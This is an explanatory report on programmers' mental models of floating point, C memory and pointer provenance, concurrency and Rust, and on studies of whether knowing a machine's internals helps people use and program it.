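Over three quarters of respondents got each of two questions wrong. The claim that `a == a` is always true fails only when `a` is a NaN. In a safety check such as `if (pressure > limit) stop();`, if an earlier error has turned `pressure` into a NaN, the comparison is false and the machine keeps running.

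The other question was about 1.0/0.0. Many people expected a NaN, which would usually spread through later calculations and show up in the output. The actual result is infinity, which can disappear in later calculations. For example, the resistance of two resistors in parallel is 1/(1/R<sub>1</sub> + 1/R<sub>2</sub>). If R<sub>1</sub> is 0, then 1/R<sub>1</sub> is infinite and the formula gives 0, which is correct for a short circuit. But if the 0 stood for a missing measurement, the program has produced a believable number without any warning. Python stops with an error on 1.0/0.0, and 71% of participants had used floating point in Python, so some may have been remembering the rules of a different language.

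### Slightly better than chance

Dinda and Hetland's participants gave a true-or-false answer to about 12.5 of the 15 questions on average, and got about 8.5 (68%) of those right. Guessing on the questions they answered would have produced about 6.3 right answers. Without the questions about a == a and 1.0/0.0, about 77% of their answers were right. Dinda and Hetland concluded that participants did only slightly better than chance, but they compared the score with the 7.5 right answers expected from guessing on all 15 questions, which understates how well participants did.

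Dinda and Hetland also chose questions that were meant to mislead. School algebra gives an answer to 13 of the 15, and someone who relied on it would get only 4 of those right. The participants clearly knew that floating point differs from ordinary arithmetic, but some overestimated the difference. Over a quarter thought that a + b and b + a could differ, although the two are always equal in floating point for ordinary numbers.

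Lucky guesses can also make people look better informed than they are. If every wrong answer was a guess, participants probably guessed right about as often, and knew only 4.5 of the answers. But people who are guessing should be wrong about half the time, and 77% of participants were wrong about `a == a`. Most of those who were wrong probably held a false belief or didn't think of NaN.

The quiz therefore shows that people who rely on floating point for their work have large gaps in their knowledge of its unusual cases. It can't show how often their programs give wrong results, since ordinary code may rarely reach these cases.

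### Training and experience

Training made little difference. The groups with the most and least formal instruction in floating point differed by about 2 questions out of 15. Dinda and Hetland thought teachers had not yet found the right way to teach the subject. Most participants had received little teaching. 26% had none, and another 31% had just one or more lectures within a course.

The best predictor of a person's score was the size of the largest program they had contributed to, which made a difference of about 4 questions. People who had worked on programs of over a million lines averaged about 11 right, but there were only nine of them. They may have learned from the work, or people who already understood floating point may have been more likely to get such jobs. Physical scientists, and engineers in fields other than computing and electrical engineering, scored at about chance, though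 they probably use floating point the most.

### Doubts about compiler options

The same people also took a shorter quiz on which optimisations depart from the IEEE standard. On average, 71% answered "don't know" to each of its four questions, compared with about 15% on the core quiz.

One question was about fused multiply-add, a processor instruction that calculates x × y + z and rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal digits, x and y are both 1.01, and z is −1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. Rounding it before adding z gives 1.02, so the final answer is 0. The fused instruction adds z to the exact product before rounding and gives 0.0001.

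Another question was about `-ffast-math`, a compiler option that, among other things, lets the compiler regroup additions as if order didn't matter. Only 29% knew that it could violate the standard. Most of the others said they didn't know, and just 3% thought it couldn't.

A third question asked for the highest general optimisation level that still follows the standard. Compilers number these levels, and a higher number usually means faster code. The quiz counted `-O2` as correct because `-O3` also allows fused multiply-add. Compiler documentation doesn't support this as a general rule:

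- According to GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*, `-O3` adds mostly changes to loops, and a separate option controls fusing. GCC turns fusing off if the user asks for strictly standard C and allows it otherwise. The level that gives up strict compliance is `-Ofast`, as GCC's manual already stated at about the time of the survey.
- Clang, another widely used C compiler, fuses operations within a single expression by default. LLVM's *[Clang][doc] -ffp-contract options and standard compliance* (2025) says that the C and C++ standards permit this, but not fusing across separate statements.
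- Intel's compiler fuses across statements by default, and Intel labels its default floating-point setting "unsafe".

The optimisation level can still affect the result indirectly. *-ffp-contract=fast* (2021) explains that other optimisations, such as copying a function's code to the place that calls it, give GCC new opportunities to fuse operations. In *FP contraction (FMA) on by default*, a discussion on LLVM's forum, one person called default fusing a "horrible idea" that broke IEEE 754. Another replied that IEEE 754 defines the fused operation but doesn't specify which C code should produce it. The quiz marked 21% of participants wrong on this question, but some of them may have given the answer that GCC's manual supports, and "Don't know" was also a reasonable reply.

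Dinda and Hetland concluded that people were overconfident about basic arithmetic but aware of their ignorance about optimisation. They inferred confidence from how seldom people chose "don't know", rather than asking about it directly. A wrong answer carried no penalty, so someone who was only 60% sure had no reason to choose "don't know". But the same people chose it readily on the second quiz, so they were willing to admit ignorance when they noticed it.

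The core question that programmers most often got wrong, about a == a, also had the fewest "don't know" answers, at 5.5%. The expression looks familiar from school, whereas `-ffast-math` looks like something to check in a manual. The familiarity of a == a may produce something like the illusion of explanatory depth. A programmer with this pattern of knowledge would look up the compiler option but wouldn't think to ask a specialist about the comparison.

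### The same quiz for software engineers

Dinda and Bernat (2021), in *Comparing the Understanding of IEEE Floating Point Between Scientific and Non-scientific Developers*, reported what happened when anyone could take the quiz. They publicised it on Slashdot, Hacker News and Reddit, websites popular with programmers, and 352 people took part between May 2018 and August 2020. Just over half were software engineers. They did better than the first group:

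| Average out of 15 | Right | Wrong | "Don't know" | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, 199 people | 8.5 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 68% |
| Second survey, 352 people | 10.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 75% |

The second group was more likely than the first to know that a == a can be false (44% vs. 17%) and that `-ffast-math` can break the standard (57% vs. 29%), but 68% still got 1.0/0.0 wrong. On the core quiz, the second group gave fewer "don't know" answers and fewer wrong answers, but the drop in wrong answers was smaller. The second group knew more about floating point, but was not clearly better at recognising what it didn't know.

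People chose to take this quiz, and those who click on a link about floating point probably know more about it than most programmers. The first paper, which contained the answers, was already public, and the Hacker News discussion was about that paper. Few respondents can have studied the answers closely, or more would have got 1.0/0.0 right. Even so, the survey can't show that software engineers in general understand floating point better than scientists do.

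Program size made hardly any difference to scores in this group, which weakens the case that experience with large programs teaches computer arithmetic. Formal training made a difference of about one question. About a third of the top tenth of scorers had no formal training, roughly the same proportion as in the whole group.

Both surveys also asked how suspicious people would be of a scientific simulation if a NaN had occurred in it. A NaN nearly always means serious trouble, but about a third of each group did not choose the highest level of suspicion.

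### Developers who train neural networks

Machine-learning developers depend heavily on floating point, and many don't expect it to change their results. For *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) emailed 19,333 contributors to machine-learning projects on the code-sharing website GitHub and got 901 valid replies.

Training a neural network normally involves random choices, such as its starting weights. A programmer can fix the "seed" of the random number generator so that every run makes the same choices. In a survey by Pham and colleagues, 63% of respondents were unaware that runs with the same seed could still give different results, and another 20% were unsure. Awareness did not correlate with experience in the field.

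The researchers had trained an image classifier 16 times with the same data, random seed, software and type of graphics chip. Its accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% overall, and from 38.1% to 90.5% on pictures of camels. Only 10% of survey respondents expected overall accuracy to differ by 2 percentage points or more.

Rounding was one cause, because the chip's parallel threads can add numbers in a different order each time, which can change how the result is rounded. The libraries also sometimes chose different methods for the same calculation. A tiny difference can grow because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) describes work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single weight by the smallest possible amount led to substantially different performance.

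Under 5% of the people contacted gave a valid reply, and the survey asked about a whole stack of software rather than arithmetic alone. Someone could know every answer in Dinda's quiz and still be surprised that rounding could affect accuracy this much. Repeating the training takes no knowledge of rounding, but researchers who expect the same result every time have little reason to do it. Pham and colleagues found 33 papers that used one of the models they had tested and reported an improvement smaller than the 2.9 points they had seen between identical runs. In 23 of those papers, the researchers didn't report repeating the training, so some of the improvements may have been luck.

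## What programmers believe about memory

Like floating-point arithmetic, C has a published standard, but its rules about memory are often unclear, and compilers and programmers don't always follow the clear ones.

C programs access much of their memory through pointers. A pointer holds the address of something, and `*p` means whatever is stored at the address in `p`. A pointer to nothing has the value `NULL`.

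### A safety check that disappears

This function should return the number that `p` points to, or −1 if `p` is `NULL`:

```
int first(int *p) {
    int value = *p;
    if (p == NULL)
        return -1;
    return value;
}
```

The author put the check one line too late. Reading through `NULL` is undefined behaviour, so the C standard lets the program do anything. An optimising compiler can therefore reason about the check like this:

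- If `p` isn't `NULL`, the check does nothing.
- If `p` is `NULL`, the program has already broken a rule on the line above, so any result is allowed.

Deleting the check is correct either way, so the compiler deletes it. In an ordinary program this rarely matters, because reading address 0 normally crashes the program before it reaches the check. But inside an operating system, address 0 may be readable. In 2009, GCC removed a check like this from a network driver in the Linux kernel, and an attacker could exploit its absence to take control of the computer. Kernel developers now compile the kernel with an option that keeps such checks.

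Compilers delete such checks because many of them are redundant, for example when the calling code has already tested the pointer. *Into the Depths of C* (Memarian, Matthiesen and colleagues) explains that programmers have to avoid undefined behaviour, and that compilers may assume they did. Compilers have used this assumption more aggressively over time, which can break code that used to work. Even CompCert's proof doesn't cover programs with undefined behaviour.

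### Asking people who should know

In 2013, Memarian and colleagues, a Cambridge-based group that included David Chisnall, gave a small number of experts 42 questions to find out what programmers thought C guaranteed. The questions worked best as a conversation lasting several hours. Every expert answered "don't know" to a question about when a program may treat the same memory as two different types of data.

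The group cut the list to 15 questions about what normal compilers do, rather than what the C standard permits, and published them online in 2015. *What is C in practice?* (Memarian and Sewell, 2016) reports 323 responses. Of these, 230 came from people with expertise in systems programming, such as writing operating systems, and 64 from people who knew compiler internals. One respondent complained that the questions "make me want to audit all my C code".

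A local variable in C has no definite value until the program gives it one. Respondents disagreed about what happens if a program reads it too early:

| What happens | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The compiler may do anything to the program | 43% |
| Any expression that uses the value is unpredictable | 13% |
| The value is arbitrary and may differ at each reading | 6% |
| The value is arbitrary but stays the same | 35% |

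The last answer makes sense to someone who pictures a variable as a place in memory, which must contain some bits. But a compiler doesn't have to give the variable a place in memory. It can use whatever is in a convenient register each time, so two reads may give different values. The most popular answer is closer to the standard, which makes many such reads undefined. Neither answer described GCC or Clang well at the time. These compilers didn't seem to use all the freedom the standard gave them, but they did transform programs in ways that made these values unstable. The second answer, which only 13% chose, was probably the closest to how they behaved.

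Another question was about padding, the unused bytes that compilers leave between the members of a structure so that each starts at a convenient address. A structure with a one-byte character followed by a four-byte integer usually has three bytes of padding. If a program sets the whole structure to zero and then fills in the two members, the padding may no longer be zero. If the program then sends the structure over a network, the padding could include part of a password left over from earlier.

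The table gives the answers on padding and three uses of pointers. The last column includes people who knew of code that relied on the practice but thought it shouldn't.

| Will it work in normal compilers? | Yes | Only sometimes | No | Don't know | Knew of real code that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting zeroed padding to stay zero | 36% | 29% | 6% | 25% | 24% |
| Subtracting pointers to two separate objects, then using the difference to get from one to the other | 48% | 26% | 13% | 11% | 36% |
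| Testing which of two separate objects has the lower address | 60% | 16% | 9% | 12% | 45% |
| Moving a pointer outside its object and back before using it | 73% | 13% | 4% | 8% | 49% |

The standard forbids the last three, but working programs use all of them. Linux and FreeBSD use subtraction to find each processor's own copy of a variable. Programs compare addresses to decide which of two locks to take first, so that two threads don't each hold one lock while waiting for the other.

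Respondents also disagreed about what happens when a program tests whether two pointers are equal. Of those, 44% thought the program would simply compare the addresses, 6% thought that pointers to separate objects would always be unequal, and 31% thought either could happen. About a third of those who answered the follow-up question knew of real code that relied on the behaviour. In the group's tests, GCC sometimes gave different results depending on whether the objects and the comparison were in the same source file.

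The respondents chose to take part, and many came from compiler mailing lists, so they probably knew more than most C programmers. The short questions also left out the code examples that the experts had seen in 2013. In a blog post, *A survey of opinions on the behavior of various C constructs*, one respondent complained of having to guess what some questions meant. The wording may therefore explain some of the disagreement, but it can't explain GCC's inconsistent answers.

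### One address and two values

The strangest result in the group's tests came from a program like this one:

```
int y = 2, x = 1;
int *p = &x + 1;
int *q = &y;
if (memcmp(&p, &q, sizeof(p)) == 0) {
    *p = 11;
    printf("%d %d %d\n", y, *p, *q);
}
```

`&x + 1` is the address just after `x`. If the compiler puts `y` there, `p` and `q` contain the same bits, and the program stores 11 at that address. Anyone who thinks of a pointer as an address will expect the program to print 11 for `y`, `*p` and `*q`. With GCC, `*p` was 11, but `y` and `*q` were still 2. With Intel's compiler, `*p` and `*q` were 11, but `y` was still 2.

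GCC had tracked that `p` came from `x`. It assumed that writing through `p` couldn't change `y`, so the compiled program printed `y`'s earlier value, 2. Compiler writers call this record of where a pointer came from its provenance. It normally exists only while the compiler is analysing the program, so inspecting memory as the program runs wouldn't reveal it.

### Accurate by whose rules?

Memarian and colleagues listed 85 questions about memory in C. The standard was unclear on 39 of them. What programmers and compilers actually did was unclear on 27, and on 27 it differed significantly from the standard. Some questions fall into more than one group. Tools that look for undefined behaviour couldn't settle the matter, as the three kinds the group tried gave "radically different results". For example, Clang's checking tools ran all 13 padding tests without a warning, while another tool flagged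 most tests involving unspecified values.

This makes it harder to test a programmer's mental model by running a C program, because the result shows only what one version of one compiler does with it. A programmer who says that comparing addresses works is right about most current compilers but wrong about the standard. If a later compiler starts to exploit the rule, the same belief about the same program will become wrong in practice too.

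Some large projects avoid the problem by turning off particular optimisations with compiler options such as `-fno-strict-aliasing`, which aren't part of the C standard. Their developers are in effect writing a dialect of C, so a belief about memory can be true in that dialect even if it is false in standard C.

### What the C committee has settled

The committee that maintains C accepted the idea of provenance in 2004. *A Provenance-aware Memory Object Model for C* (Gustedt, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) reports that compilers then relied on it for years without a clear definition. ISO's *A provenance-aware memory object model for C* (2025) defines a pointer's provenance as either empty or the identity of the piece of storage the pointer came from. In the example, `p` has the provenance of `x` wherever it points, so using it to change `y` is undefined behavior and GCC's output is allowed.

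Programs also convert pointers to integers and back, for instance to store extra information in unused bits. Under the committee's preferred model, integers have no provenance. Converting an integer back to a pointer restores the link to the object at that address only if the program had already exposed the address, for example by converting a pointer to an integer or printing it.

The blogger who criticised the survey gave the group's proposals "zero probability" of entering a revised C standard. The definition of provenance came out as a separate specification that builds on the 2018 standard, so the forecast was roughly right about the standard, though too pessimistic about the idea.

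The committee has also been shortening its list of undefined behaviours. Uecker (2026), in *Ghosts and Demons*, counts 45 items that the committee had voted by August 2026 to remove from the list for the next version of C, up from 26 in February 2025. Many are minor, such as the undefined behaviour of a source file that didn't end with a newline character. Most of the items that caused the most disagreement in the survey remain, including some reads of uninitialised variables and subtracting or ordering pointers to separate objects. Uecker suggests requiring each compiler to document what it does in the two pointer cases. Reading through `NULL` also remains undefined, so a compiler could still delete the check in `first`.

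The C standards committee, WG 14, is cautious about changes that affect old code. Its *Draft Minutes for August 17* (2026) record one member's proposal to remove `strncpy`, an easily misused function for copying text, and the reply that Google's code uses it 30,000 times.

C++, which descends from C, has gone further on uninitialised variables. Dargo (2026), in *C++26*, explains that the 2026 version of C++ reclassifies reading one as "erroneous behaviour". The read is still a mistake, but the compiler can no longer assume that it never happens, and the variable gets a definite value. The 35% who expected a stable value in 2015 were wrong about GCC and Clang, but their answer is now close to the C++ rule.

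### Two threads that both read 0

Everything so far can go wrong in a program that does one thing at a time. Sharing memory between threads adds another difficulty. Suppose `x` and `y` both start at 0, and two threads run on different processor cores:

| Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|
| `x = 1` | `y = 1` |
| read `y` | read `x` |

Each variable could be a flag that means "I am using the printer". Each thread sets its own flag to 1, then reads the other's, and prints only if it reads 0.

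Most people would work out the result by imagining the four steps in some order. Six orders keep each thread's own steps in sequence. In four of them both threads read 1, and in the other two one thread reads 0 and the other reads 1. The threads can't both read 0 in any of these orders, because the last step has to be a read, and by then both flags have been set.

On ordinary x86 and ARM processors, both threads can read 0. A write to memory may have to wait while the core gets control of the right cache line, so the core puts the write in a small private queue, called a store buffer, and carries on:

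1. Core 1 puts `x = 1` in its buffer, and core 2 puts `y = 1` in its own.
2. Core 1 reads `y` from the cache and gets 0, because core 2's write hasn't left its buffer. Core 2 reads `x` and gets 0 for the same reason.
3. Both buffers empty, and `x` and `y` become 1.

Each core checks its own buffer when it reads, so a thread's reads always reflect its own earlier writes, and the delay never affects the behavior of a program with one thread. The compiler can produce the same result by swapping the two steps within a thread, since neither depends on the other.

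Processor makers openly allow some reordering of memory operations. Downey (2018), in *Litmus Tests for Multithreaded Behavior*, notes that Intel has published short parallel programs with their allowed and forbidden results since 2007. ARM processors permit more reordering than x86 processors. Running a program is a poor way to learn the rules because unusual results may be rare. In *Litmus*, Alglave, Maranget and colleagues built a tool that runs such programs many times and uses tricks to make these results more frequent.

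A C programmer can prevent the double 0 by declaring both variables atomic, an option added in 2011. By default, the compiler then adds whatever instructions the processor needs to make the threads behave as if their steps happened in a single order. With ordinary variables, the program has a data race, which means two threads use the same memory, at least one writes to it, and nothing controls the order. A data race is undefined behaviour in C, so the C standard doesn't guarantee that the program will produce any of the three expected results.

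Batty warns in *The C11 and C++11 Concurrency Model* (2014) that it is "dangerous to use intuition" about such programs. There seems to be no study of how many programmers would predict the double 0. Aubanel pointed out in *Parallel Program Comprehension* (2020) that the standard account of how people understand code had not been tested on parallel programs. Two later studies at Aubanel's university began testing it on them.

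Bidlake, Aubanel and Voyer (2023), in *Parallel Program Comprehension*, showed 76 short C programs to 15 people with an average of 20 years' programming experience. The participants had up to a minute to decide whether each program contained a data race. They were right 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were more often right when they felt confident, but those with more years of experience did no better. Most were probably recruited through channels for specialists in parallel programming, so other programmers would likely make more errors.

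*Introductory Research of Human Factors In Concurrent Programming* (Ma, 2023) tested 85 people on a short Java program in which several threads deposit money in an account and withdraw it. They answered 67% of yes-or-no questions about the program's structure correctly, but 56% of those about how the threads ran, which is barely better than guessing. They couldn't see the code while answering, so they may have made some of the errors because they forgot it. Ma also suspected that people had misread two of the structure questions.

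Changing how a program looks may help more than memorising the rules. Sadowski and Yi found in *User Evaluation of Correctness Conditions* that people spotted threading bugs more easily when marks in the code showed every place where another thread could interfere.

### Rust as a way out

Rust is designed to be as fast as C while ruling out these errors. Python and Java also prevent programs from reading an uninitialised local variable, but they manage memory as the program runs. Rust's compiler does most of the checking in advance. It rejects a program that reads a variable before setting it, and an ordinary Rust reference can't be null. Two threads can't share a plain variable if either of them writes to it, so the example with `x` and `y` won't compile as it stands.

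Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its programmers wrote more new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Other things changed at Google in those years, but a drop that large would be hard to achieve through better training in C.

Some code, such as code that controls a device directly, can't satisfy the Rust compiler's rules. Programmers can put it in blocks marked `unsafe`, where they have to guarantee some of the rules themselves. Provenance matters in these blocks too. *rust_has_provenance*, a design document for the language, argues that Rust could hardly avoid provenance, because its compiler relies on LLVM, whose optimisations assume that pointers have it. *Pointers Are Complicated III* (2022) shows how several optimisations that each look correct can together break a valid program, so even compiler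 writers have trouble with the rules for provenance.

Experienced programmers make mistakes in `unsafe` blocks. In December 2025, Linux's developers issued the first security notice for Rust code in the kernel. The faulty block had a comment explaining why removing an item from a list was safe, but the explanation was wrong, and two threads could change the list at once. Reviewers could tell where to look because the block was marked `unsafe`, a label that has no equivalent in C.

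Rust doesn't remove the double 0. To share `x` and `y`, a Rust programmer has to make them atomic and choose an ordering for every access:

```
x.store(1, Ordering::Relaxed);
let seen = y.load(Ordering::Relaxed);
```

If thread 2 does the same with the names swapped, both threads can still read 0. This can also happen with the stricter `Release` and `Acquire` orderings, but not with `SeqCst`, the strictest. The compiler accepts all of these orderings because none of them causes a data race. It cannot detect that the programmer wanted only one thread to use the printer.

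Operations that are safe individually can also cause bugs when combined. Ma describes work by Yu Lin and Danny Dig on mature Java projects that used a table designed for sharing between threads. A common mistake was to check that an entry was missing, compute a value, add it, and then keep using that value. If another thread had added the entry in the meantime, the first thread continued with a value that wasn't in the table. A Rust programmer could make the same mistake by releasing a lock between the check and the addition.

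Safer languages largely remove the need for this knowledge when only one thread uses the memory. Most Rust programmers never need to know about provenance or padding, as long as somebody competent writes the `unsafe` code they rely on. Programmers who share data between threads still need to know which orders of events are possible, although most can avoid learning about store buffers by using locks or the strictest memory ordering. People who maintain C code will need the older knowledge for as long as that code runs.

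## Whether knowing the inside of a machine helps people use and program it

People who maintain C code may need to know about padding and provenance, but that doesn't show that teaching people how a machine works inside makes them better at using or programming it. In the early 1980s psychologists tested this by teaching some people how a device worked inside and others only which steps to follow.

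In 1983, Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran taught two groups to use a calculator that kept its numbers in a stack, as CPython's bytecode interpreter does. To work out (3 + 4) × (5 + 6), a person enters 3 and 4 and presses +, enters 5 and 6 and presses +, then presses ×. The last step works because the 7 stays in the stack during the second sum. One group learned sequences of steps for standard calculations. The other group's instructions also described the calculator's internal registers and stack. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review from the National Academies Press, the groups did equally well on standard calculations, but the group taught about the registers and stack did better on unfamiliar ones. The review doesn't give the size of the difference.

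### A control panel from a starship

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) describes a similar experiment in much more detail. Kieras and Bovair built a panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights, and asked 40 people to learn how to make the last light flash. Half of them first studied a diagram that presented the panel as the controls of a weapon on the starship *Enterprise*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster to a main and a secondary accumulator, and the selector and buttons sent it from one of the accumulators to the weapon. Three of the lights showed whether the power supply, the booster and the main accumulator were working, and the last one flashed when the weapon fired. The other half never saw the diagram or heard the story.

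Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for a working device and eight for a faulty one. Kieras and Bovair made some procedures needlessly long. If the booster's light stayed off, for example, nothing could work, but the procedure still had people set the selector and press the button before they reported a fault. The researchers tested everyone twice that day, asking for shortcuts the second time, and again about a week later.

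| | With the diagram | Steps only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn one procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct over all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Took a shortcut after a week, when one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

Learning the diagram took more time than it saved in training. People needed an average of 1,141 seconds (about 19 minutes) to study it and pass a quiz, and they then learned the ten procedures about 760 seconds faster than people who hadn't studied it. The other benefits came later, when they made fewer mistakes and operated the machine faster. Someone who had to run a few fixed procedures for an afternoon would have done better with the list of steps.

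The diagram made little difference to the most routine task. After a week, 99% of the people who had studied it could fire from the main accumulator when everything worked, compared with 95% of the others. When the secondary accumulator had failed and they had to switch to the main one, 100% of those who had studied the diagram could do it, compared with 63% of the others.

Studying the diagram also led to some mistakes. People who had studied it were more likely to conclude that the device was broken without pressing the button to find out. This mistake accounted for 28% of their errors and 5% of the other group's. They also often failed to use what they knew. In one fault, the main accumulator's light was on but the weapon didn't fire, so the problem had to be in the weapon and trying the secondary accumulator was pointless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway, apparently because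 they had simplified the procedures to "try one, then the other". After a week, only 11% of the diagram group handled this fault correctly, compared with 21% of the others.

In a second experiment, ten students had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five with the diagram took an average of 7.4 actions to find the first procedure, which needs at least 7. Four of the five without it started with a procedure that needs only 5 actions, and took an average of 26 to find it. Students without the diagram tried combinations from left to right or guessed at rules such as "second in a row won't work". Some suspected a trick, and one complained, "You guys are changing the rules".

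Practice removed most of this difference. On their first run through the faults, students without the diagram took 23.1 actions per fault and those with it took 9.2. By their third run, the students without it took 8.2, about the same as the diagram group's 8.4 on its second run, though three of the five ran out of time before the experimenter judged their performance steady. Knowing the inside had mainly spared people a period of trial and error, which could have far more serious consequences on a real machine than on a toy panel.

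*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* says that Kieras and Bovair found no benefit from a model of the device. The review appears to be mistaken, since Kieras and Bovair's own report describes a benefit.

### Which facts about the inside help

The diagram, the story and the explanation of how the parts worked had been presented together, so any of them might have caused the improvement. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated them by giving each of 30 students one of four introductions to the panel. Two groups learned which control affected which part, one with the starship story and one without it. A third group got the story and its invented physics, including dilithium crystals and rings of stored energy, but nothing about the controls. This group had its own diagram and had to pass a test on the material. The fourth group got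 neither the story nor the information about the controls. All the students then had to work out what to do in ten situations, and Kieras counted the actions they tried in each.

| Average number of actions | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the controls | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Which control affects which part | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Only the information about the controls made a statistically significant difference. Each of the groups in the top row had just five people, so the physics may have helped a little without the experiment detecting it. But any help from the physics was small compared with the help from a plain diagram with meaningless names for the parts.

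The useful knowledge was also shallow. Students didn't need to know what an accumulator was, as long as they knew that the selector chose between two of them. Kieras and Bovair had already proposed that knowing how a machine works inside helps only when people have to work out what to do and the knowledge lets them do so. They said neither condition holds for the telephone, which almost everyone can use though hardly anyone knows how the network routes a call.

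If the same is true of programming, a lesson on the machine should be judged by what a programmer can do with it. It is then worth teaching that neighbouring numbers arrive from memory together, but how a cache's transistors hold a bit is less useful, like the detail about dilithium crystals. This is an extrapolation from a panel with eight controls and lights, where a diagram could show every path. No such diagram exists for a modern processor, and its makers keep part of the design secret.

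### Ticket windows and filing cabinets

In experiments, Richard Mayer showed some novices a diagram of the computer before they read a manual for a language similar to BASIC. The diagram depicted input as a ticket window and storage as a filing cabinet. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* reports that these students later did better at programming and at recalling what they had read. The diagram described the machine implied by the language and left out the circuits, so the result supports teaching du Boulay's notional machine rather than hardware.

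In another of Mayer's experiments, learners who had to describe each new kind of statement in terms of objects on a desk later did better on new and complex programming problems. The benefit may have come as much from the effort of putting the statements into their own words as from the picture of a desk.

Other results in the review are less encouraging. Schlager and Ogden taught students to search a database by giving them either a model of the system or a set of methods. Both helped students learn the kinds of search they covered faster, but students had difficulty with searches that fitted neither. A model of the inside is supposed to be most useful on those problems, so this one may have left out what the new searches required. Rumelhart and Norman explained a text editor by comparing it to a secretary, a card file and a tape recorder, each of which explained something the others didn't.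 People did well with the editor overall but sometimes relied on the wrong comparison.

### Users whom nobody taught

Most people who use a computer never see a diagram of it, and they form their own idea of how it works. Mayer and Bayman asked students who had used calculators for years to predict what the display would show after various key presses. Some thought the calculator worked out a result as soon as they typed a number, some when they pressed plus, and others only when they pressed equals. A wrong model of a calculator does little harm. All of the students could presumably still add up a bill, because they would press equals at the end whichever model was right.

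A wrong model may do more harm in computer security. Wash (2010), in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, interviewed 33 people about threats to their home computers and identified eight "folk models", four of viruses and four of hackers. People used these models to decide which security software to install and which expert advice to ignore. Some thought a virus was a badly written program that did harm only if someone chose to run it, so they believed that being careful about downloads was enough protection. Others thought hackers would never bother with them because hackers went after rich or important people.

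Wash argues that botnets exploit the gaps in these pictures. A botnet is a large group of computers that an attacker has secretly taken over, often to send spam or attack other machines. The attacker can use anybody's computer and has reason not to damage it, so someone who expects a burglar or a prank has no reason to take precautions.

Interviews can't establish that the beliefs came first. A person who finds antivirus software annoying could come up with a theory of hackers to justify doing without it. Wash and Rader, in *Too Much Knowledge?* (2015), followed up with a survey of a large representative sample of American internet users. People with only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers were the most likely to say they took precautions. Perhaps people without firm beliefs follow expert advice, while those with confident but incomplete beliefs decide for themselves which advice applies.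 The survey relied on self-reports, and people may take fewer precautions than they say they do.

Having a more accurate picture doesn't necessarily change behaviour either. In 2015 Ruogu Kang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people to draw how the internet works. Those with a technical background drew more of its layers and organisations, and saw more places where somebody could get at their data. But the researchers found no direct link between technical background and what people did to protect themselves. Knowing how the internet is laid out, like knowing the invented physics in Kieras's experiment, doesn't show people which specific steps to take. People can benefit from specific advice, such as "install updates promptly", without knowing what a packet is.

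### Assembly language as a way to teach programming

Universities have long taught assembly language partly in the hope of making students better at programming in other languages. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, many students have programmed only in Python when they start the course on computer organisation. *Enhancing High-Level Language Concept Comprehension through a Notional Machine Approach* (Nath, 2024) describes how the course changed in 2023 to build on what they knew. Students now write assembly programs like those in a first programming course, such as a simple paint program, and run them on an emulator that displays the contents of memory. The lecturer presents all computing as an exchange of data between registers and memory, and illustrates this with a cartoon of a cash transaction.

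One exercise uses linked lists, in which each item holds the address of the next. Students first see a cartoon of characters who each live in one city and point to the city where the next character lives. Then they find the same list in the emulator's memory, where each item takes up 8 bytes, 4 for its value and 4 for the next address. The exercise is promising by Kieras's standard because it gives students knowledge they can reason with. A student who has watched two items hold the same address might more easily understand why changing a Python list through one name changes it under another.

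Nath surveyed students about their own knowledge but didn't test whether it helped them use or program a machine. In autumn 2023, 209 students rated their agreement with nine statements before the assembly exercises and five afterwards, and he compared the statements in pairs. Students reported large gains in their knowledge of assembly and of how a processor and memory work together. But the paired statements were worded differently. Beforehand, students rated whether they were familiar with the basic design of a computer, and afterwards whether their understanding of it had improved. A student who had learned a little but still knew hardly anything could honestly agree much more strongly with the second statement.

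Students' answers about seeing how high-level languages relate to assembly, the comparison closest to the course's purpose, showed no significant change. Before the exercises, students were fairly hopeful that assembly would improve their skills in other languages. Afterwards, they agreed somewhat less strongly that the emulator had helped them understand practical applications. These statements also differ, so the drop is no better as evidence than the gains. The study had no comparison class and did not measure how well the students programmed in Python or C. In a survey from an earlier term, 82% thought that knowing C or C++ would have helped them with assembly, which is the reverse of the benefit the course was meant to provide.

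*Self-Explaining the Notional Machine to Improve Novice Programmers' Learning and Mental Models* compares two versions of an online tutor for beginners, and so has a comparison group, which the Santa Cruz course and Lu and Krishnamurthi's tutor lacked. In both versions, students watch videos and then explain the material to themselves, but only one version refers to the notional machine. This design can separate the benefit of the notional machine from the benefit of explaining, which Mayer's desk experiment couldn't do. The abstract mentions an evaluation of both versions but not which did better.

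### What a trial with professionals would need

None of these experiments measured how well professional programmers do their jobs. Most participants were students or beginners, the devices and programs were small, and the longest planned delay before a test was a week. Surveys of working developers can't show whether this knowledge helps them. Scores on the floating-point quiz, for example, differed little with formal training, but people weren't assigned to it at random, so the quiz can't show how much the training helped.

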